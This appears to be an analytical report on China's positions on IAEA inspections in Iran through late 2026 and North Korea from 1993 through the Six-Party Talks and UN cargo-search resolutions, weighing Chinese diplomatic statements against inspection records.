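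China's stated reason is that resolutions backfire. In November 2025, its ambassador to the IAEA, Li Song, told the Board that history had repeatedly proved that forcing through confrontational texts "can only add fuel to the fire" (Li 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)*).

Iran's behaviour gives him considerable support. Iran began removing 27 IAEA cameras around the time of the June 2022 vote, and days after the November 2022 vote it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent at its Fordow plant. It announced new centrifuges after the November 2024 vote. On the day of the November 2025 vote, its foreign minister declared an inspection arrangement with the IAEA terminated.

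Two episodes don't fit the pattern of Iran retaliating against resolutions. Iran opened the two disputed sites in 2020 after a resolution demanded it, and it made its deepest peacetime cut in access in February 2021, when the Board had passed no resolutions for eight months. It is also unclear whether Iran would have given answers if the Board had passed no resolutions at all. According to an Associated Press report in Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), Iran has failed since 2019 to give technically credible answers about the uranium traces. Iran's retaliation is a reason to use resolutions carefully, but China has opposed all of them.

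### The date of the non-compliance finding

Sources disagree about when the Board found Iran in non-compliance. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026), in the October issue of Arms Control Today, dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates it to 12 June 2025, and the Associated Press also puts it in June 2025.

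The correct date for the Board's finding of non-compliance is 2025. The four governments that sponsored the June 2026 resolution said in their joint statement introducing it that the Board had determined non-compliance "one year ago" (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2026). Ynetnews reports that in June 2026 the Board only regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy the non-compliance.

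China attributes the breakdown of inspections to the Israeli and American bombing, which may explain why Iran has since closed its damaged plants to inspectors. But the bombing cannot explain the conduct that led to the Board's finding. The Board made that finding the day before the first bombs fell, and it concerned questions that had been open for more than six years.

### The snapback dispute of 2025

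On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council of Iran's "significant non-performance" of the deal. This started the 30-day snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The three had offered to postpone snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, so for them it was partly a way to get inspectors back in.

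China objected on legal and political grounds. With Russia and Iran, it argued that the Europeans had failed to keep their own promises under the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure, so their notification had no legal effect. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's uranium stock was many times the permitted size. The United States supported them. Five years earlier, in August 2020, the United States had itself tried to use snapback after leaving the deal, and the three European governments had agreed with China that the United States had no right to do so.

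Li (2025) made the political objection in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 5*, delivered to the Board on 11 September. Two days earlier, Grossi and Iran had agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. Li praised the agreement and urged both sides to carry it out "as soon as possible". He warned that snapback could end the whole diplomatic process. He also called for "strict international verification under the IAEA framework" and promised another 1.35 million yuan, roughly $190,000, for the IAEA's work in Iran. The sum is small next to the $10.4 million a year that Hibbs once estimated for inspecting Iran, but China was still helping to fund inspections while it opposed snapback.

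China and Russia then tried to extend resolution 2231 by six months. The extension would have formally preserved the IAEA's mandate to monitor the deal, although Iran had long since stopped observing most of its terms. On 26 September only Algeria and Pakistan joined them in voting for the draft, with nine members against and two abstaining. A draft to keep the sanctions lifted had failed by the same margin a week earlier. The Western governments consider the old resolutions to have come back into force on 28 September.

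### Which inspection mandate survived

On 18 October 2025 China, Russia and Iran wrote to the UN that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and in full. They argued that snapback had failed, so the older resolutions had not come back into force. Li told the Board in November that it had "concluded its deliberations" on monitoring under resolution 2231. By this account, only Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement under the NPT remained.

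The European and American governments hold that six earlier Security Council resolutions are in force again. The resolutions' requirements include the open-ended access duty of 2006 and the 2010 order to apply modified Code 3.1. The Board's resolution of 20 November 2025 also asked Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the restored Council demands, so China's vote against it was also a vote against this wider mandate. The Board has since adopted the Western reading in its own work. In June 2026 it discussed Iran under an agenda item covering "relevant provisions" of Council resolutions. EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026) reproduces the item's title.

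The dispute matters most for undeclared sites. Under the safeguards agreement alone, the IAEA would have to request a special inspection, whereas the 2006 resolution lets it ask for access without that step. Under either reading, Iran owes inspectors access to the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, because it declared both long ago and they are covered by the safeguards agreement, which China says is still in force.

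### What the strikes did to inspection

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) says the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) says Iran cited security and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Iran later let inspectors back into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones.

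The Cairo agreement was supposed to reopen the rest to inspectors. Li blames its failure on the Europeans, who went ahead with the snapback of UN sanctions within weeks. The timing fits his account, although nobody can know whether Iran would have opened the bombed plants if the Europeans had waited.

A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. In mid-June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding to stop the fighting. Its 14 points set out broad agreements in principle, according to a Reuters report carried as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), and Grossi said inspections would go ahead. Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. The two governments had set a 60-day deadline for a nuclear deal, which passed in August without one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* page. Fighting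 broke out again. In November Iran's foreign ministry said inspection of the nuclear sites had not yet been discussed, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *俄罗斯、中国和伊朗称对话解决关于保障国际原子能机构监督问题的唯一途径* (2026).

China calls the two bombing campaigns the root cause of the breakdown. In Xinhua's *Political confrontation cannot solve Iranian nuclear issue* (2026), Li also points out that the attacks of June 2025 came straight after the Board's resolution, though this does not establish that the resolution caused them. Li's argument about the damaged plants is stronger. Inspectors were visiting them until the bombing began, and an attack on a plant under IAEA safeguards gives any government a reason to wonder what it gains by admitting inspectors. But the bombing does not account for the loss of the Additional Protocol in 2021 or for the unexplained uranium traces.

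### The referral of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran still refused to engage with the agency, which could not verify the affected plants or the material in them. Eight days later the agency's Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. One of the Board's 35 members could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Support had risen from 21 votes in June to 23, and abstentions had fallen from ten to eight, so China's argument was not winning over undecided members.

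Li told the Board that taking the matter to the Security Council "offers no way forward", in Global Times' paraphrase, and urged the parties to return to the process that the June memorandum opened. In a joint statement quoted by Davenport and Rostampour, China, Russia and Iran said the decision "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter.

The legal objection is hard to sustain. The IAEA's Statute directs the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, and the Board had found non-compliance fifteen months earlier. China had voted against that finding and could argue that it was wrong, but China's opposition did not invalidate the Board's decision.

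China had taken the opposite view in February 2006, when it voted to report Iran to the Security Council even though Iran was still voluntarily acting as though the Additional Protocol were in force. By September 2026 Iran was admitting inspectors to far fewer places and held uranium enriched much closer to weapons grade. On access alone, the case for referral was stronger in 2026. The obvious difference in Iran's favour is that two foreign militaries had bombed its plants in the meantime.

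### The joint statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 Russia read out a statement to the Board on behalf of China, Iran and itself. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV quotes it at length in English in *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026). The three governments argued that the attacks, and the threat of more, had made normal safeguards at the affected plants "materially impracticable", and that insisting on them unconditionally would not help the IAEA to resume its work in full. They said this could happen only after military action ended, "all threats of renewed aggression" were removed, and there were credible assurances that neither attacks nor threats would recur.

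These terms are very demanding. Outsiders can observe a ceasefire, but a threat may be only a remark by an American president or an Israeli minister. The statement does not specify who decides when the threats have ended or whether an assurance is credible, so in practice Iran would decide. The IAEA cannot meet any of the conditions itself, so its access would depend on the conduct of two governments over which it has no authority.

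In the Chinese text carried by Sputnik's *俄罗斯、中国、伊朗声明：只有在袭击停止的情况下，国际原子能机构才有机会在伊朗恢复核查工作* (2026), resuming inspections becomes "possible" only if the conditions are met. Even if the United States and Israel met all of them, Iran would not have committed to opening a particular plant by a particular date. In 2015, by contrast, China agreed to a procedure that limited the number of days between a request for access and a decision.

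The language draws on force majeure, a rule in the general law of state responsibility that excuses a state from an obligation while an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance "materially impossible". According to Davenport and Rostampour, Iran's ambassador used those words in September about access to the bombed plants. The November text uses the weaker word "impracticable", but greater difficulty or danger does not normally count as force majeure. Collapsed tunnels or unexploded bombs might delay a visit to a particular hall, but they would not prevent Iran from sending the IAEA a written account of its uranium, which it has also declined to do. Iran could reply that such an account would show its enemies where to aim, but that risk would not make sending it impossible.

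The November statement is also somewhat inconsistent with the September one. In September the three governments complained that the Board was politicising a technical matter, but ten weeks later they made that matter depend on military and diplomatic assurances from Washington and Israel.

The three cited Iran's authorisation of every inspection scheduled at Bushehr in 2026 as proof that it still took its safeguards obligations seriously. This shows that Iran has not shut the IAEA out completely, and that inspectors can work in the country despite the danger. But Bushehr is an undamaged power station, and the missing highly enriched uranium was last known to be elsewhere.

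### No technical obstacle, and a stock nobody can count

The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered the next day. According to Murphy, they told the Board that Grossi had repeatedly made clear there was "no current technical reason" keeping inspectors out of the affected plants, and that the inspectors had long been ready to return. They accused Iran of "stonewalling". The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

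The Western argument refutes the claim that access is physically impossible, but it does not address Iran's fear of another attack. A damaged building may be safe for an engineer to enter even while the government fears it will be bombed again. The United States, which joined in making the argument, was one of the two states that had bombed Iran.

Delay reduces what the IAEA knows about Iran's enriched uranium. Its last estimate, from the time of the June 2025 attacks, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent usual in weapons. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has one. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

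Inspectors normally measure such material, then use seals, cameras and repeat visits to check that nobody has moved it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and by November 2026 it had been without it for almost a year and a half. Inspectors would now have to find the containers and measure the contents again. If some were missing, they would have to work out whether bombs had buried the material or Iran had moved it. Xinhua notes that Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant in Isfahan province that it declared in 2025. They therefore cannot rule out that Iran has somewhere to enrich the material further.

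On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not ask to inspect attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). He also said that Iran had no objection in principle to readmitting inspectors to all its plants, and described the suspension as a wartime security measure, according to Rahman (2026), in *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. China had called on the IAEA to condemn the strikes a year earlier, but Eslami's demand goes beyond the reported conditions of the joint statement that China endorsed on 18 November.

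### Has China dropped inspection, or only pressure?

Until late 2025, the evidence suggested that China objected only to pressure on Iran, not to inspections. China opposed findings against Iran, sanctions and referrals, but it helped pay for the IAEA's work, tried to extend resolution 2231 and wanted the Cairo agreement carried out quickly. It could have done all this because it thought threats made Iran less cooperative, while still wanting inspectors in Natanz.

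The joint statement of November 2026 is harder to explain that way. In it, China endorsed conditions under which Iran may postpone an existing obligation for as long as Iran feels threatened. China could have condemned the bombing, opposed every sanction and still asked Iran, without threatening it, to admit inspectors during a lull or at least to submit the overdue account of its uranium.

China has not renounced inspection. It still recognises Iran's safeguards agreement and cites the visits to Bushehr as an example of cooperation. But at the plants where inspection matters most, it now wants access to follow a political settlement. The Western governments want access first, partly because negotiators cannot set limits on a uranium stock whose size and location they do not know.

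## What inspections did China back in North Korea?

Inspectors in North Korea could not establish how much bomb material the country had made, the same difficulty they met much later in Iran. China voted against reporting North Korea to the Security Council over this in 1993, and almost certainly voted in favour in 2003. From 2003 to 2008 it chaired the Six-Party Talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. The six agreed on site visits, document reviews and staff interviews. They never agreed on sampling, although China's last draft contained wording that could have covered it.

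### The waste sites of 1993

Samples that inspectors took in 1992 contradicted North Korea's claim that its plutonium and liquid waste at Yongbyon both came from a single round of reprocessing in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency could not tell whether any undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

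Waste from earlier rounds of reprocessing could have settled the question. In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two sites at Yongbyon. One had no nuclear purpose. At the other, they saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, but the agency later learned that it also had a level below ground. The agency asked to return and take samples there, and to visit another site across the road from a known waste store.

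North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt if there was reason to think they were relevant to safeguards. It also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. On 9 February 1993, the agency formally requested a special inspection.

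China and Libya voted against the IAEA Board of Governors' 1 April decision to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, according to The Independent. Pakistan was among those that abstained.

China abstained rather than veto Resolution 825 of 11 May 1993, which called on North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT and to comply with its safeguards agreement. The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 825 (1993)* records 13 votes in favour, none against, and abstentions by China and Pakistan.

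Beijing mainly objected to sanctions, which the resolution did not mention. The Independent reported that China feared they would set a precedent. North Korea had also warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. South Korea nevertheless regarded the vote as a diplomatic victory, because the North could no longer count on China's backing.

China went a little further in 1994. North Korea had agreed to inspections at its seven declared sites, and a team worked there from 1 to 15 March. On 21 March the Board found the country in "further non-compliance" for blocking inspection work that the agency considered indispensable, according to *completion of inspections urged*. Ten days later the president of the Security Council read out a statement on the inspections. The UN Security Council's *Security Council 3357th meeting* (1994) reproduces the statement, which imposed no penalty.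 The president issues such a statement only when no member objects, so China accepted this one.

The IAEA's Board imposed the first penalty on 10 June, when it voted to cut off most technical aid to North Korea. Whitaker (1994), in *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea*, reported that North Korea immediately stopped guaranteeing the continuity of safeguards and said it would ask the only two inspectors in the country to leave. Chinese diplomats later argued that pressure on Iran had the same effect. The crisis ended that October with an agreement between Washington and Pyongyang, to which China was not a party.

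### What had changed by 2003

On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's Board again voted to report North Korea to the Security Council. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003) gives the result as 31 to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. It does not list the supporters, and two of the Board's 35 members did not vote. But China had a seat and did not abstain, so it was almost certainly one of the 31.

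The evidence was much simpler in 2003 than in 1993, when the case had depended on the IAEA's laboratory analysis of plutonium and on information from a third party about two buildings. A government could doubt that analysis, but it had no similar reason for doubt in 2003. North Korea had by then openly expelled the inspectors, announced that it would restart its reactor and other plants, and declared that it was leaving the NPT. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board that he could no longer verify anything about the country's nuclear material.

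The resolution was also easy for China to accept. It demanded that North Korea take whatever steps the IAEA considered necessary, but it expressed support for diplomacy and did not ask for sanctions. Even so, Russia called the referral premature and counterproductive. It had been willing to vote for the referral if the United States and North Korea opened direct talks.

At the time, China was also discussing multilateral talks with Washington. *North Korea and Six-Party Talks* (Wilder and Allen, 2009), a White House file for the incoming Obama administration, lists a call between Presidents George W. Bush and Jiang Zemin on 7 February, five days before the vote. Bush insisted on talks that included other countries. Jiang replied that North Korea had so far refused that format but he would keep working on it. The first round of the Six-Party Talks took place in August, on China's initiative.

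The Acronym Institute's collection of reactions includes statements from Japan and Russia but none from China, so China's motives can only be inferred. The vote on North Korea is still better evidence of China's own position than the Iran votes of 2005 to 2012. China always sided with Russia in those votes, but on North Korea it accepted a finding and a referral that Russia would not support.

### Four agreements and their gaps

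The Six-Party Talks produced four texts that dealt with inspection. All were joint documents, so they do not show who wrote which sentence.

The joint statement of 19 September 2005 set the goal of "verifiable denuclearization" of the Korean Peninsula. North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and "existing nuclear programs", and to returning "at an early date" to the NPT and IAEA safeguards, according to *Verifying North Korean nuclear disarmament* (2018) by IPFM, an international panel of experts on bomb materials. This meant accepting, in principle, inspection across the whole country.

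However, the statement gave no date for the return of safeguards and no rules for inspections in the meantime. The word "existing" also left room for a dispute about uranium enrichment, which Washington suspected and Pyongyang denied. The six were to proceed by "action for action", with each side taking a step in return for one by the other. North Korea could therefore ask for something every time it admitted an inspector.

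The talks soon stalled. Kim's *The Six-Party Talks and President Obama's North Korea Policy* describes how the US Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao that it accused of helping North Korea with counterfeiting and other crimes. North Korea refused to negotiate under sanctions, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device.

**The plan of 13 February 2007** brought the IAEA back. North Korea was to shut and seal its main plants at Yongbyon within 60 days and receive a first delivery of 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. It missed the deadline, but on 14 July it shut five facilities: the small reactor that had produced its plutonium, the reprocessing laboratory, the fuel fabrication plant and two larger, unfinished reactors. IAEA staff confirmed the shutdown and installed seals and surveillance equipment.

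This was the most practical inspection the talks achieved, but its purpose was narrow. IAEA staff could tell whether anyone restarted an idle plant. The plan gave them no authority to investigate how much plutonium North Korea had made, where it kept the plutonium or whether it had other plants.

**The agreement of 3 October 2007** required North Korea to go beyond a shutdown and disable the reactor, the reprocessing laboratory and the fuel plant, so that restarting them would take about a year. North Korea also had to provide a "complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes by 31 December. In return, the other five parties promised a total of one million tons of fuel oil or equivalent aid, and the United States agreed to move towards taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

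Kile (2009) points out in *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation* that the agreement did not specifically address uranium enrichment or North Korea's suspected nuclear help to Syria. It also did not require the six parties to agree on how to check the declaration, an omission North Korea used throughout 2008.

North Korea gave its declaration to Chinese officials on 26 June 2008, almost six months late. It had already given the United States more than 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon, some dating to 1986. American experts began comparing the records with earlier intelligence estimates.

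**The communiqué of 12 July 2008**, which China released as chair, contained the first inspection rules. Experts from the six countries would carry out "visits to facilities, review of documents, interviews with technical personnel" and any other measures the six agreed on unanimously. Chinese experts could therefore have been among the inspectors entering North Korea.

The communiqué did not specify whether the "facilities" included places that North Korea had not declared. It set no notice period and did not mention samples. Any further measure needed unanimity, so North Korea could veto it. Iran had no such veto under the access procedure that China accepted seven years later.

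*Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*, by Crail, also notes that the communiqué gave the IAEA a small role. The six parties "can welcome" the agency to provide advice and assistance "when necessary". North Korea wanted to minimise the agency's role, and the others accepted this for the time being. China had insisted in 2006 that the IAEA must remain the main mechanism in Iran's case, but it was willing to give the agency a secondary role in North Korea to get inspections started.

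### What a sample can reveal

Sampling mattered because North Korea had written the 18,000 pages itself. It declared about 31 kilograms of separated plutonium, but American estimates, according to Kim, ranged from 40 to 50. North Korean officials told Selig Harrison, an American analyst, that they had put the declared plutonium into weapons, and Kim reports that it could be enough for four or five warheads. At that rate, the difference between the declaration and the American estimates would be enough for roughly one to three more.

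A laboratory can test such a declaration in several ways, such as comparing the mixture of plutonium isotopes in a sample with the operators' records of how long they ran the fuel. The two should agree, because uranium fuel contains more of the heavier plutonium isotopes the longer it stays in a reactor.

Samples can also show when workers separated the plutonium from the fuel. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from almost nothing. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1, or about 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. If a country claims to have reprocessed fuel only once but its plutonium has several ages, the claim is probably false.

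A third test uses graphite from the reactor's core. Neutrons change the impurities in the graphite, so a sample can indicate how much plutonium the reactor has produced over its lifetime, even if the operators have lost or falsified their records. Inspectors who could only visit the reactor, read the logbooks and interview the staff would not have this independent measurement.

At the U.S. Department of State's *Briefing on North Korea With Special Envoy for the Six-Party Talks* (2008), Paula DeSutter, the official in charge of verification, said that analysing the samples was too technical to do on the spot. The United States planned to take them out of the country and have a U.S. air force laboratory examine them. She said the IAEA took such samples all the time. But North Korea had been caught out by samples in 1992, and it now faced having its main adversary's military analyse new ones.

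### Two accounts of what North Korea promised

In July 2008 the United States proposed much more detailed inspection rules. According to IPFM, the proposal covered plutonium, uranium enrichment, weapons, testing and nuclear exports, and included measures to find undeclared work. Kile reports that some American officials saw it as a test of North Korea's intentions, while others warned that Pyongyang would never accept such intrusive terms. Crail writes that Chinese, South Korean and American negotiators discussed the protocol in bilateral meetings, partly to decide where they could be most flexible. China was therefore helping to shape the demands months before it produced its own draft.

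The United States also refused to take North Korea off the terrorism list until the two sides agreed on strong verification. North Korea pointed out that the October 2007 agreement contained no such condition. It stopped disabling the Yongbyon plants on 14 August and accused the United States of wanting to search anywhere it pleased for samples. In September it barred IAEA inspectors from the reprocessing laboratory.

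From 1 to 3 October 2008 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, held talks in Pyongyang. On 11 October Washington announced an agreement on verification and removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) summarises the terms Washington believed it had obtained. A month later, North Korea's foreign ministry gave a very different account of the agreement.

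| | American proposal, July | Washington's account, October | Pyongyang's account, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Full access on request, including military sites | Access by mutual consent | None; visits only to declared sites at Yongbyon |
| Samples | Inspectors may collect and remove them | Sampling and forensic work agreed | No samples |
| Documents | Access to records | Access to records, some of which inspectors may take home | Inspectors may "confirm" documents |
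| Interviews | Scientists, technicians and managers, at any site | Agreed, according to officials, though missing from the summary | Technicians |
| Activities covered | Plutonium, enrichment, weapons and exports | Plutonium, and any enrichment or exports | Work at the declared Yongbyon sites |

Part of the explanation is that the October agreement was only partly in writing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., NK Agree on Draft Verification Plan* describes a joint document and verbal understandings. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, later implied that North Korea had agreed in writing to interviews, questions about its facilities and access to operating records. American officials said it had verbally accepted sampling. The State Department declined reporters' requests to see the agreement because the six parties had not yet adopted it.

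According to AFP's *Pyongyang says it never agreed to nuclear sampling* (2008), North Korea's foreign ministry said that international standards such as sampling were not part of the October agreement. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* notes that this statement addressed the written agreement and did not rule out a verbal one. However, the Korea Times (2008) reported that North Korea denied ever promising to allow sampling.

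No public evidence settles whether North Korea agreed to sampling. Kile cites a senior American official who reportedly acknowledged that no written, audio or video record of such a commitment existed. A North Korean negotiator may have made a verbal promise that his government later disowned, or the Americans may have thought the North Koreans were offering more than they meant to.

China learned the American version early, when Hill wrote to its chief negotiator, Wu Dawei, on 8 October to explain what the two sides had agreed, including on undeclared sites. Wilder and Allen say Hill intended the terms to be the basis for a six-party protocol. But Asian diplomats told the Arms Control Association that Washington had shared little about its verbal agreements. They also wondered why Pyongyang would put in writing what it had just insisted on leaving unwritten.

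By then, Washington had also softened its demand from access "upon request" to access by "mutual consent", which gave North Korea a say over every undeclared site, including its nuclear test site and military bases. DeSutter defended the change by pointing out that inspectors always depend on the host for transport, escorts and entry. That is true in practice, but a government that breaks a duty to admit inspectors is in a weaker position than one that merely withholds its consent.

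### China's draft of December 2008

The six delegations met in Beijing on 8 December. China spent most of the day talking to the other five separately, and the joint session that evening lasted about an hour. Hill (2008), in *Evening Walkthrough at the Six-Party Talks*, told reporters that China's task as chair was to combine the delegations' positions in a single document. China had also heard the American and North Korean accounts of a recent bilateral meeting in Singapore. North Korea did not reject sampling at this session, and like the others it reserved comment until it had seen the Chinese text.

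China handed out its draft the next day and then resumed separate consultations. Hill said the text drew on several countries' papers, including the American one, according to Capital FM's *China draft studied by nuclear envoys*. Japan's negotiator found "many places" that needed improvement. His South Korean counterpart, Kim Sook, wanted to replace ambiguous expressions with ones that inspectors could clearly verify.

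The Chinese drafts were deliberately ambiguous about sampling. The Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* confirmed with diplomats that the drafts avoided the word "sampling" and referred instead to "scientific verification procedures" and "international standards". The report attributes no other phrases from the Six-Party inspection texts specifically to China. Negotiators also considered keeping the main document vague and putting the terms on sampling in a second, unpublished paper, according to The Korea Times' *China Issues Draft of Verification Protocol Over NK Nukes*.

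China did not release the draft at the time, so outsiders can judge only these fragments. They do not show whether China wrote a second paper, or how it handled undeclared sites, notice periods and the removal of samples. Rice later said that the parties had agreed on about 80 per cent of the protocol. But Bezlova (2008), in *NORTH KOREA*, reported that they had not decided who would carry out inspections, when and where, or whether the IAEA would take part. Her account suggests that they still disagreed about more than a single word.

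Hill said on 10 December that most delegations were prepared to work with the Chinese text, but North Korea was not. It would not agree in writing to sampling at that stage. It argued that the second phase of the talks covered only disablement and a declaration, and that verification belonged to the third phase, when it would dismantle the programme. It would carry out the limited checks it had already accepted in writing, and appeared to leave open the possibility of discussing samples later.

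North Korea had a reasonable case based on the text of the October 2007 agreement, which required no verification protocol. Its position was less convincing as a means of verification, because the other governments would have had to keep rewarding a declaration of 31 kilograms without knowing whether it was true.

The talks ended on 11 December without a protocol or a date for another round. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said the six parties had reached "some consensus" but still disagreed on some issues.

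### Did China want access, or only agreement?

China's wording looks evasive at first because it omitted "sampling", which would have let Washington claim that it had obtained samples and Pyongyang claim that it had not. The October agreement had just collapsed for that reason. If the six parties had signed China's version, the same dispute would probably have recurred when inspectors arrived at Yongbyon to take samples and North Korean guards refused to let them in.

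But the phrase "international standards" implied sampling, which is a routine part of IAEA practice. Washington had itself demanded a verification plan consistent with international standards. North Korea evidently understood the phrase the same way, since its foreign ministry had cited sampling in November as an example of the international standards it had not accepted. China put the phrase into its draft a few weeks later. If China, as chair, had wanted an agreement on any terms, it could have copied North Korea's preferred list of visits, documents and interviews, which the six parties had already approved in July.

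China's conduct during the talks was less impressive than its draft. A diplomat in Beijing told Bezlova that the Chinese saw little point in pressing North Korea further while it was waiting for the Obama administration. They may have been right, since Bush had only weeks left in office. But China also declined to use its aid as leverage. Japan, South Korea and the United States wanted to make further energy aid conditional on a verification agreement, but China and Russia said they would continue their deliveries. The United States had already shipped its full 200,000 tons of fuel oil, so it had none left to withhold.

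This suggests that China wanted inspectors to have real access, but only on terms that North Korea would accept. Its draft was probably firm enough to support sampling if Pyongyang cooperated, but as far as outsiders know, it contained nothing that would have helped inspectors if Pyongyang turned them away. The United States had also put agreement ahead of access in October, when it accepted a verbal promise on samples and mutual consent for undeclared sites. China kept to this approach after Washington had decided to demand more.

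### The inspectors leave

The existing monitoring continued for four months after the talks ended, with IAEA staff remaining at Yongbyon. By January 2009, North Korea had completed eight of the 11 agreed disablement steps. That month it also allowed a South Korean team to examine 14,800 unused fuel rods at the complex, because Seoul was considering buying them.

On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. The Security Council, including China, condemned the launch in a statement on 13 April. The next day North Korea announced that it would never return to the Six-Party Talks, ended its cooperation with the IAEA and told the inspectors to leave. They removed their seals and switched off their cameras at Yongbyon on 15 April, and flew out the following day without taking the samples that the talks had failed to secure.

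## What has China done when North Korea refused inspectors?

Between October 2006 and December 2017, China voted for ten UN Security Council resolutions that imposed or tightened sanctions on North Korea. The first two also ordered the country to give the IAEA any access it needed. Later ones required other governments, China above all, to search North Korean cargo. China enforced these rules unevenly, and since 2018 it has resisted new penalties.

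### The order to admit inspectors

The UN Security Council made its broadest demand for access five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. Paragraph 6 of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1718(2006)* (2006) ordered North Korea to follow its old safeguards agreement and, beyond that, to provide "such access to individuals, documentation, equipments and facilities" as the IAEA considered necessary. Like the clause on Iran that China voted for two months later, the paragraph sets no limits on where or when inspectors may go. It binds North Korea even if the country's withdrawal from the NPT was valid.

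On 12 June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Council repeated the order almost word for word in resolution 1874. By then the inspectors had been gone for eight weeks. In 2013 the Council again told North Korea to comply strictly with its safeguards agreement, but left out the demand for wider access to people and documents. Its restated nuclear demands in March 2016 and in September and December 2017 mentioned only giving up the programme in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner". The earlier orders still apply, so the IAEA lost no legal rights. But Council members had probably stopped expecting inspectors to return soon, and they focused on restricting trade and shipping instead.

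### From a request to a duty to search

Customs officers and navies can search North Korean cargo without entering North Korea. They may stop a shipment of centrifuge parts, but they cannot find out how much plutonium the country has. China is responsible for most of this work because it has a long land border with North Korea and handles nearly all its official trade.

| Resolution | Searches on a state's own territory | Ships |
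|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | Requested, "as necessary" | No separate rule |
| 1874, June 2009 | Requested, if there are reasonable grounds for suspicion | Searches on the high seas requested, with the flag state's consent; if it refuses, it must send the ship to a port |
| 2094, March 2013 | Required, if credible information gives reasonable grounds | Ports must turn away ships that have refused a search, with a few exceptions |
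| 2270, March 2016 | Required for all North Korean cargo, with no suspicion needed | Ports must turn away ships suspected of carrying banned goods, with exceptions |
| 2375, September 2017 | As in 2016 | Consent still needed on the high seas, with new penalties for refusal; a ban on passing goods to or from North Korean ships at sea |
| 2397, December 2017 | As in 2016 | States must seize and search suspect ships in port, and may do so in territorial waters |

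China voted for the first of these clauses but objected to it the same day. China Daily's *China hopes the United Nations Security Council's latest move can help* (2006) reports that China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, called resolution 1718 "firm and appropriate" but said that China did not approve of inspecting cargo to and from North Korea. According to The Washington Times (2006), he also said that China would not carry out such inspections. China could refuse without breaking the resolution because the Council had only "called upon" states to act.

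Wang's objection came amid a wider dispute over the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an American-led arrangement begun in 2003 whose members cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their parts. A 2006 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, predicted that Washington would use the PSI as its main means of carrying out the new clause. China has not joined. Its foreign ministry says China shares the initiative's aim but worries that members might stop ships in ways international law does not allow. On the high seas, a foreign navy normally needs permission to board a merchant ship from the country whose flag it flies, with a few exceptions such as piracy. The PSI also has no governing body in which China could vote, whereas in the Security Council China could amend or veto the rules.

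By 2009 China was more willing to accept searches, but still wanted limits. The United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009) reports that China's representative called inspections a complex and sensitive issue. He said governments should act only on reasonable grounds and sufficient evidence, and should never use or threaten force.

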